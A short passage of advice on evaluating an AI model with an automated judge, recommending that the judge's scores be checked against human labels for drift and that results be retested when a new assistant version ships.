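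The company should also monitor the judge. If the judge's scores on live outcomes stay level while human scores fall, its errors have changed, and the company should not use it for another search until people have labelled new outcomes. A new version of the assistant can change the outcomes, so the company should replay and test the setting again before relying on the old results.
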